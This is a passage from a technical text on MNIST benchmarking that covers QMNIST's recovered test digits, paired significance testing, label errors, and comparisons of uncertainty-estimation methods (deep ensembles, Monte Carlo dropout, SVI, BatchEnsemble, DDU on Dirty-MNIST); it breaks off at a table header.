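Yadav and Bottou called the result QMNIST. In at least three quarters of the training images, no pixel differs from the original by more than 1 on the scale of 0 to 255, and the largest difference in any image is 3. These figures are calculated after realigning 147 images (about 0.25%) that are shifted by one pixel. The researchers adjusted their processing using only training images, so the test images provide an independent check. A version of LeNet-5 trained on MNIST had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test digits and 0.81% on their reconstructions. A larger difference in error rate on the other 50,000 digits is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the reconstruction.

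### Old digits and new

Yadav and Bottou then tested a range of classifiers on the official 10,000 digits and on the recovered 50,000. The table gives the results for classifiers trained on the ordinary MNIST training set. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are convolutional networks developed for photographs. The last four entries come from an online MNIST challenge. The rise is relative to the official error rate.

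| Classifier | Official 10,000 | Recovered 50,000 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (k = 3) | 2.95% | 3.19% | 8% |
| MLP, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% | 25% |
| SVM | 1.47% | 1.80% | 22% |
| LeNet-5 variant | 0.82% | 1.08% | 32% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 43% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 24% |
| Challenge network b | 0.86% | 0.97% | 13% |
| Challenge network d | 0.58% | 0.69% | 19% |
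| Challenge network c | 0.46% | 0.56% | 22% |
| Challenge ensemble a | 0.24% | 0.32% | 33% |

Every error rate was higher on the recovered digits, but only two neighbouring pairs swapped places in the ranking: VGG-11 with ResNet-18, and the LeNet-5 variant with challenge network b. The networks in each pair had differed by only 0.04 percentage points, or four images, on the official digits. The ensemble with the lowest error on the official digits also had the lowest on the recovered ones.

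The settings that worked best on the official test set were mostly also the best on the new digits. This was true of the number of neighbours and the SVM settings. For MLPs with one hidden layer, the best size was 700 units on the official set and 1,100 on the new digits, but the difference matters little because all the networks with 300 to 1,100 units performed about equally well on both sets.

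Yadav and Bottou attribute the higher error rates to repeated use of the test set, and conclude that this "testing set rot" exists but is far less severe than people had feared. The evidence that the effect is small is better than the evidence that it exists. All the classifiers were tested on the same two sets of images, so the ten increases in error rate are not independent findings. If the official 10,000 images happened to be slightly easier than the rest, every classifier would have a higher error rate on the rest.

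There are some signs that the official test digits are easier than the recovered ones. A nearest-neighbour classifier has little to tune apart from the number of neighbours, yet its error rose by 0.24 points. A rise of that size could still be chance. The designs of VGG-11 and ResNet-18 were not based on the MNIST test digits, but their errors rose by about as large a fraction as those of the others. The census half of the official test set comes from 48 people, so a few neat writers could have made the set easier. The share of student digits does not explain the rise, because it is close to half in both sets.

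Whatever the cause, this experiment controls the source of the images more tightly than similar ones on photographs, because the makers of MNIST drew the 10,000 original test digits and the 50,000 recovered ones from one pool. Benjamin Recht and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with higher errors and the models ranked in a similar order, but they had to collect new photographs, which might have been harder to classify than the old ones.

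### Why the order is more reliable than the scores

Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to researchers comparing classifiers on the same images. Some test digits are hard for almost every network. If a test set contains many of them, all the error rates go up, but the differences between networks change much less.

Suppose network A makes 80 errors on the 10,000 digits and network B makes 95, a difference of 0.15 percentage points. If each network had faced its own random set of 10,000 digits, the standard error of that difference would be

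√[(0.0080 × 0.9920 + 0.0095 × 0.9905) / 10,000] ≈ 0.0013

or 0.13 points. The observed difference is only 1.1 times as large, so it could easily be chance.

Now suppose both networks were tested on the same digits and 60 of the errors are shared. Those 60 contribute nothing to the difference. What remains is 20 digits that only A misclassified and 35 that only B misclassified, and the standard error becomes

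√(20 + 35) / 10,000 ≈ 0.00074

or 0.074 points. The difference is now twice its standard error. By the criterion that Yadav and Bottou use, B is worse than A with 95% confidence if the difference is at least about 1.7 standard errors, so this comparison passes.

The gain depends on how much the errors overlap. With only 20 shared errors, 60 errors would be unique to A and 75 to B. The standard error would be 0.116 points, so the same difference of 15 errors would no longer be statistically significant.

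Yadav and Bottou add that as few as four extra errors can be enough if they all fall on one side. That number is slightly too low, because their formula is an approximation that works better for larger counts. If two networks were equally good, four disagreements out of four would all go against a given network with probability 1/16, or 6%, which just misses the 95% standard, while five out of five would meet it.

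Pairing also limits the damage from reusing a test set. A researcher who makes many comparisons will find some apparent differences by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted probability of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. In Yadav and Bottou's example, one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170, including 40 that only the first makes and 10 that only the second makes. The conclusion that the first is worse still holds after correcting for up to 4,545 comparisons. The first classifier's own error rate is much less certain. After only 50 experiments, its 95% confidence interval widens to 2% ± 0.5%, which includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

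Their example has a comfortable margin, but the same calculation for A and B gives a series of only two comparisons. Many claimed improvements on MNIST are about as small as the difference between A and B, and researchers typically try far more than two versions of a method. Pairing helps to explain why the broad order of classifiers held up, but it does not make every gain of a tenth of a point reliable.

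Comparing methods on MNIST at this level of precision also requires information that most papers omit. Published error rates of 0.80% and 0.95% don't show whether the two networks share 60 errors or 20. Authors would have to publish the prediction for each test digit to make the comparison possible.

### Fifteen wrong labels

NIST labelled the SD-7 characters with the help of its own recognition system, and a person checked every label, but a few may still be wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) searched for label errors in MNIST and nine other image, text and audio datasets.

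The researchers first narrowed the search with a small convolutional network. It gave ten probabilities for each test image, without having trained on that image's label. From these predictions they estimated how many labels were wrong, then picked out the images for which the probability of the official label fell furthest below that of another label. This produced 100 suspected errors. Five paid online workers looked at each one and chose between the official label, the network's suggestion, both and neither.

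For 85 of the 100 images, at least three workers agreed with the official label. Northcutt and colleagues counted the other 15 as errors, which is 0.15% of the test set. Of those, a majority of workers chose the network's suggestion for ten and rejected both labels for three. No answer had a majority for the remaining two.

MNIST has the lowest label error rate of the ten collections. The rate is 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.8% for ImageNet. But the count of 15 errors in MNIST is probably too low, because nobody checked the 9,900 digits that the network did not flag, and this method would have missed any wrong label to which the network gave a high probability. Some of the 15 original labels may also be correct. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that even a unanimous correction is sometimes wrong, and the workers saw only the image and could not ask the writer which digit was meant.

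Fifteen doubtful labels matter little for an ordinary baseline with 150 errors. In a comparison between two such networks, most of these labels would probably be among the shared errors and cancel out. They matter more for claimed error rates of 0.1% to 0.2%, which correspond to 10 to 20 errors.

A network that read every digit as most people do would be wrong, by the official labels, on the ten digits for which the workers agreed on another answer. Its error rate would be 0.10%, or up to 0.15% depending on the five digits without an agreed answer. A network with fewer than ten official errors must have given the official label for at least one of those ten digits. That could happen by luck, because the training set contains similar mistakes, or because someone kept the version of the network with the best test score.

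Two networks with 20 official errors each, or 0.2%, could differ by a factor of six in the number of real mistakes they made. A network that gave the corrected answer on all ten digits with corrected labels, and also missed the five unclear ones, made only five real mistakes. A network that matched all 15 official labels made 30, with 20 on other digits and ten on the digits with corrected labels.

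Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. At an error rate of 0.1%, the standard error on 10,000 digits is about 0.03 percentage points, or three images. A drop in the record from 0.13% to 0.10% is therefore weak evidence that the newer network reads digits better, even if every label is correct. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels in ImageNet and CIFAR-10 did not change the ranking of the models they tested, but they did not run that comparison on MNIST.

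### What a score on this test supports

A low error rate on the MNIST test set is good evidence that a network can read digits by people whose writing it was not trained on, because no writer appears in both the training and test sets. Error rates on the recovered digits are within a few tenths of a percentage point of those on the original test set. But the test writers come from the same two groups as the training writers, American census workers and high-school students of the early 1990s. They wrote in boxes on the same kind of form, and the same programs cut out, shrank and centred their digits.

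Evidence about anything beyond those conditions has to come from other sources. Yadav and Bottou judge that a change in the data is far more dangerous than overuse of a suitable test set, and the figures from 1992 support them. Switching from digits written by census workers to digits written by students quadrupled the error of Grother's classifier, while switching from the official test digits to the recovered ones raised most error rates by an eighth to a third.

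Researchers can also use QMNIST to study the original shift, because it records the writer and source of every digit. They can train a network only on the census workers' digits and test it on the students', as the competitors did in 1992. The differences between these digits arose naturally as the handwriting was collected, unlike rotation or blur added by computer.

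## The 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted digits

Moving from the census workers' digits to the students' gives researchers one natural shift of a fixed size. To see how a network behaves as a shift grows, they alter the test digits by computer, usually by rotating them or sliding them sideways. Ovadia and colleagues used both alterations in 2019 to compare seven ways of getting probabilities from a neural network and to see whether a network's confidence falls along with its accuracy. One method led on the digits but not on photographs, so the comparison also tests how well a ranking on MNIST carries over to other images.

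### Temperature scaling

The simplest of the seven, which the paper calls "vanilla", is the plain softmax of one trained network. Temperature scaling adds a single number T, and divides every logit by it before the softmax:

pₖ = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Researchers train the network as usual, freeze its weights and pick the T that gives the best probabilities on the validation images. A T above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the digits. In the earlier example, with a logit of 2.2 for "3" and 0 for "8", setting T to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.75. The digits' ranking by probability doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same.

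Guo and colleagues had found that temperature scaling calibrates networks well on i.i.d. test images, but T is fitted on ordinary images and then applied equally to all others. Suppose T is 1.5 on the validation digits, and a rotated digit produces a logit for the wrong class that is 6 higher than the logit for the only other plausible class. Temperature scaling then reduces the confidence in the wrong answer only from 0.998 to 0.982.

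### Monte Carlo dropout

After training a network with dropout, programmers normally switch all its units back on and scale the weights to compensate. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed to leave dropout running. Each pass of an image through the network then uses a different random subset of units, and the prediction is the average over S passes:

p̄ₖ = (1/S) Σₛ pₖ(x; Wₛ)

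where Wₛ stands for the weights that remain active in pass s. The method needs no change to the network or its training, only more computation for each image.

Gal and Ghahramani justify the method with a Bayesian argument. Ordinary training finds one good set of weights, although many other sets would fit the training digits about as well. A Bayesian method gives every possible set a probability based on how well it explains the data (the posterior distribution) and averages the sets' predictions. This takes far too much computation for a neural network, so practical methods approximate it. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout before every layer of weights amounts to one such approximation.

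For their MNIST experiment, Gal and Ghahramani trained a LeNet and tested it on twelve images of the same 1, each rotated further than the last. They ran every image through the network 100 times. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the remaining five as 7. On the first image, the logit for 1 was well above the others in every pass. On the middle images, the ranges of the logits overlapped, so the probability of a 5 could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1 depending on which units were active. Gal and Ghahramani argue that a system should pass such an image to a person.

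The experiment illustrates the idea with a single digit and does not measure how well the method works across the test set. It also departs from the theory, because the LeNet had dropout only before its last layer, as was usual in convolutional networks at the time. Ovadia and colleagues later tested that arrangement as a separate method, and it did worse.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same design. Each trains on the whole training set from a different random start, and the prediction is the plain average of their probabilities:

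p̄ₖ = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ(x; θₘ)

where θₘ are the weights of network m. Averaging lowers confidence when the members disagree. Take three invented members and a rotated 7:

| | Probability of 2 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Member B | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Member C | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Each member is at least 85% confident, but the ensemble's confidence is only 36%. The ensemble still wrongly answers 2, but its probabilities are better, with a Brier score of 0.067 compared with an average of 0.116 for the members. Because the Brier score is a squared error, the averaged prediction can never score worse than the average of the members' scores, and the gap grows with their disagreement. If all three members had assigned a probability of 0.95 to 2, averaging would have changed nothing.

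Cireşan and others had long used ensembles of networks to reduce errors on MNIST. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believed they were the first to study how ensembles affect uncertainty estimates. One of their tests used notMNIST, which contains images of the letters A to J in many typefaces, at the same size as the MNIST digits. The ensemble's entropy on the letters rose as they added networks, and it rose faster than Monte Carlo dropout's entropy did as they added passes. Monte Carlo dropout remained very confident about some of the letters.

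### Stochastic variational inference

Stochastic variational inference (SVI) replaces each weight with a bell curve that has its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts both, which doubles the number of parameters. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave a practical way to do this, which they called Bayes by Backprop. The quantity to minimise is

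F = KL[q(w) ‖ P(w)] − E_q[log P(D | w)]

where q is the learned distribution over the weights w, P(w) is a prior distribution chosen before training, and D is the training data. The second term is the usual training loss, averaged over weights drawn from q. The first is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from the prior. It keeps the curves wide unless the data give a reason to narrow them.

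One training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number ε from a standard bell curve for every weight.
2. Set the weight to w = μ + σε. With μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and ε = −1.2, for example, w is 0.38.
3. Run a batch of digits through the network and compute the loss F with these weights.
4. Work out by ordinary backpropagation how F changes with w, and from that how it changes with μ and σ.
5. Adjust μ and σ slightly to reduce F.

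To classify a new digit, the program draws many sets of weights and averages the predictions, as with dropout.

Blundell and colleagues tested MLPs with two hidden layers on MNIST, using 50,000 digits for training and 10,000 for choosing the settings. They tried two priors on the weights, a single Gaussian and a mixture of a wide Gaussian and a very narrow one. The mixture lets most weights stay near zero while a few grow large.

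| Test error | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| SVI, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| SVI, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

SVI with the mixture prior did about as well as dropout. It was 0.15 points more accurate with 400 units per layer, but the differences in the two larger networks, 0.01 and 0.04 points, are too small to be meaningful on 10,000 images. With the Gaussian prior, SVI did no better than plain training. The accuracy of an SVI network therefore depends on the prior, which the method's name does not specify.

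They also used the learned distributions to find unnecessary weights. They ranked 2.4 million weights by |μ|/σ, which is low when a weight's sign is uncertain, and set the lowest 95% to zero. The error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%, or five digits, which shows that σ helps identify which weights matter. The MNIST experiments measured only error rates, so they do not show whether the network's probabilities are reliable.

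### Treating only the last layer

Randomising only the last layer takes less computation. Last-layer dropout applies dropout just before the ten outputs, and last-layer SVI learns distributions only for the weights that feed them. The rest of the network is fixed, so a program needs to run it only once per image. The mathematics is also easier for some networks. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) contrasts last-layer models with networks that have a distribution over every weight, for which exact calculation is intractable.

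The table applies Ovadia and colleagues' cost formulas to their MLP of 784-200-200-10, with the number of samples and members that they used.

| Method | Stored numbers | Computation per image, relative to one pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax or temperature scaling | 199,210 | 1 |
| Last-layer dropout | 199,210 | about 4 |
| Last-layer SVI | 201,220 | about 4 |
| Deep ensemble, 10 members | 1,992,100 | 10 |
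| Monte Carlo dropout, 300 samples | 199,210 | 300 |
| SVI, 300 samples | 398,420 | 300 |

If the earlier layers turn a strange image into the same 128 or 200 numbers as a typical 7, nearly every version of the last layer will classify it as a 7, so random variation in the last layer cannot reveal that the earlier layers have failed.

### How the comparison worked

Ovadia and colleagues tested the seven methods on MNIST with the MLP and the LeNet variant described in the section on LeNet-5. They saw similar trends in both and reported only the LeNet results. They trained every network for 20 passes through the data and used an automatic search to find the batch size, learning rate and dropout rate that gave the highest log-likelihood on the 10,000 held-out digits. They preferred log-likelihood to accuracy because it is a proper scoring rule. For SVI, they replaced every layer with a version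 that learns distributions over the weights. They repeated each experiment ten times.

They then tested the trained networks on the rotated digits, the digits shifted sideways and the letters of notMNIST. When a shift pushed part of a digit past one edge of the image, that part reappeared at the opposite edge. They had not used such images to train or tune any of the methods.

Accuracy fell for every method as the shift grew and differed little between methods, while Brier scores differed more clearly. SVI was the least accurate method on the ordinary test digits, but under strong shift it had the best Brier score by a wide margin. Temperature scaling did well on the ordinary digits, but under shift it did worse than nearly every method except the plain softmax.

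Confidence accounts for the difference between the two measures. SVI was the least confident method overall, and a larger share of its high-confidence answers was correct. On the notMNIST letters, most methods gave confident predictions with very low entropy, while SVI's predictions had higher entropy. Some confident answers are understandable, since an I can look like a 1 and a B like an 8, but this resemblance does not justify confidence about an A or an F.

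Someone who had only the MNIST results would choose SVI wherever the data might change.

### A different order on photographs

The same paper repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 80 distorted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths. The table gives Brier scores over the distorted versions. The scores are summed over the classes without dividing by the number of classes, so a uniform guess scores 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The lower quartile reflects mild distortion and the upper quartile reflects severe distortion.

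| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.667 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.215 | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.754 |
| SVI | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.604 | – |
| Temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.726 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.259 | 0.416 | 0.728 | 0.723 |
| Plain softmax | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.733 |
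| Last-layer SVI | 0.246 | 0.431 | 0.732 | 0.766 |

Deep ensembles ranked first in every column. They also did best on internet discussion group posts, bacterial DNA sequences and, at most levels of shift, online advertisement records. Ovadia and colleagues conclude that the order of the methods on MNIST "is not reflective of their ordering on other datasets".

Ensembles ranked first on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the order of the other methods changed, although the paper describes the order as consistent. Monte Carlo dropout was second on CIFAR-10 by the median. On ImageNet, its Brier score was worse than the plain softmax's, although its calibration error was lower. The evidence that ensembles lead on photographs is strong, but the evidence for any order below them is much weaker.

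An ensemble of ten networks has ten times the parameters of one, so its lead could have come from its size. The researchers tested this by doubling the number of filters in single networks, with and without dropout, and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong shift. On CIFAR-10, most of the benefit of ensembling came from the first five networks.

Results on digits and photographs have also differed for other methods. Bui and Maifeld-Carucci (2022), in *Benchmark for Uncertainty & Robustness in Self-Supervised Learning*, gave classifiers a second task during training, such as identifying how the pieces of an image had been shuffled. The shuffling task raised accuracy on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs from 66.2% to 71.0%, but lowered accuracy on distorted digits from 77.6% to 71.4%. Calibration also improved on the photographs and worsened on the digits. They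 used LeNet-5 for the digits and a much larger network for the photographs, so either the images or the network could explain the difference. Ovadia and colleagues' comparison has the same limitation, because they also changed the network along with the data.

### Why SVI led on digits

Part of the explanation is that SVI is hard to fit to large networks. On MNIST, Ovadia and colleagues simply applied it to every layer. For CIFAR-10, they had to restrict it to one layer in each block of the network, remove batch normalisation (a standard component), change the non-linear function and tune the starting values carefully. They report no results for full SVI on ImageNet.

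SVI failed badly on the advertising data, where about a quarter of the advertisements led to a click. Its Brier score was 0.512 and its calibration error 0.254, and both stayed the same however much of the data the researchers scrambled. A model that answered "no click" with near certainty every time would get almost exactly these figures. SVI was the most cautious method on digits, but here it had apparently settled on the same confident answer for every advertisement.

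SVI fell behind elsewhere because of its difficulty with large networks, but the severity of the shift may explain why it beat ensembles on MNIST. A network that always assigns a probability of 1 to its predicted digit has an average Brier score of 0.2 × (1 − accuracy). Assigning a probability of 0.1 to every digit scores 0.09, which is better when accuracy is below 55%.

Rotation pushes accuracy far below 55%. In Manchingal's doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), an ordinary convolutional network classified only 24% of MNIST digits correctly after rotations between 60 and 120 degrees. If it had given every answer a probability of 1, its Brier score would have been 0.152. If it had instead given each answer a probability of 0.24 and spread the rest evenly over the other digits, and its mistakes were also spread evenly, it would have scored about 0.088, barely better than the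 uniform guess. At such angles, a method can therefore outscore others by giving every answer low confidence, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The CIFAR-10 distortions were milder. Even at the upper quartile, the plain softmax scored 0.747, better than the 0.9 of a uniform guess, so general caution would have helped less. SVI's ranking on CIFAR-10 also fits this account. It was sixth of the seven methods at the lower quartile, third at the median and second at the upper quartile. As on the digits, it ranked higher as the damage increased, but the distortions were never severe enough to put it first.

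SVI was right more often than the other methods when its confidence was high. This seems to count against this explanation, because it suggests that SVI could distinguish good answers from bad ones. But a plain network with a very high temperature would show some of the same pattern, because only the clearest images would still reach high confidence. A useful control would raise the plain network's temperature until its average confidence matched SVI's, and then compare their Brier scores.

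SVI's low confidence on MNIST may also come partly from short training. Blundell and colleagues found that plain training converged fastest, and that SVI overtook dropout only after about 600 passes through the data. Ovadia and colleagues trained for 20 passes, with a different network and a faster optimiser, so the numbers are not directly comparable. But weight distributions that had not finished narrowing would produce the low accuracy and low confidence they saw.

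Rotation causes a further problem with the labels. A 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and vice versa, and these two digits make up about a fifth of the test set. A network that read every upside-down image exactly as a person would, with complete certainty, would have an accuracy of no more than about 80% on the original labels and a Brier score of at least 0.04. The test penalises confidence in these cases even though the network reads the rotated images correctly, which again favours cautious methods.

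The swapped digits can account for only a small part of the results, however. Manchingal's ordinary network was least accurate around 90 degrees and recovered to 38% between 120 and 180 degrees, presumably because 0, 1 and 8 look much the same upside down. Also, sliding a digit sideways doesn't turn it into another digit. Repeating the comparison without the 6s and 9s at large angles would show how much they contribute.

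### Rotated digits in recent papers

Researchers still use rotated digits to support new methods. Manchingal proposes a network that assigns belief to sets of digits, such as "6 or 8", and to single digits, then converts these beliefs into ordinary probabilities. She compared it with a plain convolutional network, a Bayesian network and an efficient ensemble. The table gives their accuracy on digits rotated by random angles within each range.

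| Range of rotation | Set-based network | Plain network | Bayesian network | Ensemble method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60° to 0° | 78.4% | 74.4% | 75.1% | 71.7% |
| 0° to 60° | 81.5% | 80.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| 60° to 120° | 26.3% | 23.9% | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| 120° to 180° | 38.5% | 37.5% | 37.8% | 36.4% |
| 0° to 360° | 47.7% | 45.9% | 46.1% | 44.1% |

The set-based network led in every range, which is better evidence than a lead in any single row. The order of the other networks varied. For example, the Bayesian network beat the plain one on digits turned one way by up to 60 degrees but lost to it on digits turned the other way. On digits with random noise, the Bayesian network was the best of the four at low noise levels, and the set-based network was the best at most of the higher levels. Even on MNIST, then, the ranking depends on the kind of shift.

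Manchingal also gives examples of single digits. Her plain network classified a rotated 8 as a 6 with 99.95% confidence, while the set-based network classified it correctly with about 50% confidence. All the methods classified a rotated 3 correctly at 30 degrees in either direction and incorrectly at larger angles, where the Bayesian network's entropy hardly rose. Such examples illustrate possible mistakes but don't measure how common they are, and an author can choose them after seeing the results.

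*Dirichlet-Based Monte Carlo Dropout for Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (2026) rotates digits through a full circle to test a variant of dropout. Uncertainty stays low for the 0 at every angle because its shape barely changes, but it stays high for an inverted digit that a person would also find ambiguous. This is a more sensible use of rotation than counting errors against the original labels, because it tests whether uncertainty rises when the image actually becomes harder to read.

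Other recent comparisons leave digits out. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares versions of SVI, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, ships and medical slides. The shift in the slides is natural, since it comes from hospitals that use a different make of scanner. A survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), lists weaker performance than ensembles under shift as one drawback of variational methods. That agrees with the 2019 results on photographs but contradicts those on digits.

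### Looking inside BatchEnsemble

The main objection to deep ensembles is their cost. BatchEnsemble tries to reduce it by giving all the members one shared grid of weights, W, and letting each member i rescale the rows and columns:

Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

Here rᵢ holds one number per row, sᵢ holds one per column, and ∘ multiplies the grids entry by entry. In a layer that connects 200 units to 200 others, an ordinary ensemble needs another 40,000 weights for each new member, while BatchEnsemble needs 400. But averaging helps only if the members disagree, and BatchEnsemble's members can differ only through rᵢ and sᵢ.

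*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared BatchEnsemble with other methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results on the most severely distorted photographs, with four members or four dropout passes. Disagreement here is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. For the three invented members above, it would be 1.10 − 0.36 = 0.74.

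| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.323 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.206 | 0.176 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.308 | 0.008 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like the single network, and its members' predictions hardly differed. It saved memory but little training time. The team trained every member on every image, which took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the full ensemble and 15 for one network.

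To find out why the members agreed, Zamyatin and colleagues used MNIST and an MLP with hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units, about a quarter of the size of the one in the 2019 comparison. Because an MLP has no convolutional filters, they could apply the rescaling directly to each weight matrix. They measured how often two members gave different answers and how closely their weights pointed in the same direction.

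Agreement on ordinary test digits would prove little, since two networks that are each wrong 2% of the time can differ on at most 4% of the images. The team therefore also used distorted digits and pictures of clothing. The BatchEnsemble members still gave nearly identical answers, and their weights were almost parallel. One member deviated slightly on the unfamiliar images, but the other three gave nearly the same answers as one another. The members of an ordinary ensemble differed considerably in both their answers and their weights.

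This study used MNIST to examine a mechanism and photographs to rank the methods. This is a better use of the digits than in the 2019 comparison, because it doesn't require the ranking of methods on digits to carry over to other data. The explanation still has to hold in larger networks, and the disagreement of only 0.008 on CIFAR-10 is direct evidence that it does in at least one.

Zamyatin and colleagues acknowledge that the inventors of BatchEnsemble had reported better results, with larger networks and much longer training. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), BatchEnsemble had the best uncertainty scores of the methods tested on a shifted version of Adult, a standard table of census records, even though its members disagreed far less than those of a deep ensemble. Near-identical members may explain why BatchEnsemble gains so little on images, but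 a lack of disagreement does not by itself make a network's probabilities poor.

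## Dirty-MNIST: ambiguous digits and images that are not digits

A network's confidence in its prediction may be only 0.5 because the writer left the top half of the digit open, so that it could be a 4 or a 9. Its confidence may also be 0.5 for a picture of a sandal, because its training data contained no sandals. A user cannot tell from the confidence alone which problem has occurred.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the image itself, so more training data cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and suitable training data reduces it. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, give a practical reason to separate the two. A system that fails to identify a visible but unfamiliar object should ask a person. If something hides the object, the system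 should take another picture, because a person would do no better with the same one.

### Splitting an ensemble's entropy

The disagreement score in the BatchEnsemble comparison is one part of the standard method for separating the two uncertainties. For an ensemble of M networks,

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

where pₘ stands for the ten probabilities from member m and p̄ for their average. The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members measures aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder I is the disagreement score, also called the mutual information, and measures epistemic uncertainty.

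Suppose two ensembles of ten networks both assign an average probability of 0.5 to "4" and 0.5 to "9". The total uncertainty of each ensemble, measured as the entropy of its average prediction, is ln 2, or about 0.69.

| Members' predictions | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten give 0.5 to "4" and 0.5 to "9" | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Five are certain of "4" and five of "9" | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

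Any single member of the divided ensemble has an entropy of 0, which gives no sign of the disagreement. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) proves more generally that if two images have the same total entropy but the members disagree more about one of them, some members must have lower entropy on that image than on the other. A single network can therefore look most certain on an image that an ensemble would mark as unfamiliar.

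The formula also has a weakness, which de Jong and colleagues discuss. If every member assigns a sandal a probability of 0.1 for each digit, the average entropy reaches its maximum of 2.3 and the mutual information is zero, so the formula scores the sandal as an extremely ambiguous digit.

### Blended digits and clothing

Nearly all digits in ordinary MNIST are clear, so high total entropy usually means that an image is unfamiliar, and splitting the entropy into its components seems unnecessary. Mukhoti and colleagues listed ten papers on detecting unfamiliar images and found that only two had tried mutual information.

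They built Dirty-MNIST to expose the difference. It mixes ordinary MNIST digits with an equal number of new ones, called Ambiguous-MNIST, which they made as follows:

1. Encode two MNIST digits with a variational autoencoder, mix the two codes, and decode the mixture into one image.
2. Let an ensemble of ordinary digit classifiers assign probabilities to the image, and draw several labels at random from these.
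3. Discard images on which the ensemble's mutual information is high, since these are probably junk.
4. Choose from the rest, class by class, to cover a wide range of entropy.

If the ensemble assigns equal probability to 4 and 9 for an image, the image's labels will be a mixture of both, so training on many such images pushes a network towards predicting 0.5 for each.

The out-of-distribution images come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, shoes and bags in the same 28 by 28 pixel format as MNIST. The network is not trained on these images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had earlier used the letters of notMNIST as out-of-distribution images, but they did not include deliberately ambiguous digits that could be confused with the letters.

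### Measuring how familiar an image is

Mukhoti and colleagues wanted to separate the two uncertainties with one network instead of an ensemble. Their method, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), uses the softmax entropy only to measure ambiguity. It measures familiarity using the features z, the list of numbers that the last convolutional layer produces for an image.

After training the network, they collect the features of all the training images and fit a multidimensional bell curve to each class. The density at z is

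q(z) = Σₖ πₖ N(z; μₖ, Σₖ)

where πₖ is the share of training images in class k, and μₖ and Σₖ are the mean and covariance of that class's features. This takes one pass through the training set. For a new image, low density means that the image is unlike the training data and that the softmax should be ignored. If the density is high, the softmax entropy indicates whether the digit is clear or ambiguous.

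The method fails if the network gives a sandal the same features as a digit, which Mukhoti and colleagues call feature collapse. To prevent it, they want distances between features to stay roughly in line with distances between images:

K₁ d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K₂ d(x₁, x₂)

Here f turns an image into features, and K₁ and K₂ are positive constants. The lower limit keeps the features of different images apart, and the upper limit stops small changes to an image from causing huge changes in its features. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, help maintain the lower limit. Spectral normalisation, which restricts how far a layer can stretch its input, helps maintain the upper one.

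### The usual baseline fails

Mukhoti and colleagues trained a LeNet, the larger convolutional network VGG-16, and a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation on Dirty-MNIST. Only the ResNet-18 has residual connections. The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a random clothing picture gets a higher uncertainty score than a random digit, and would be 50% for guessing.

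| Network | ECE on digits | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
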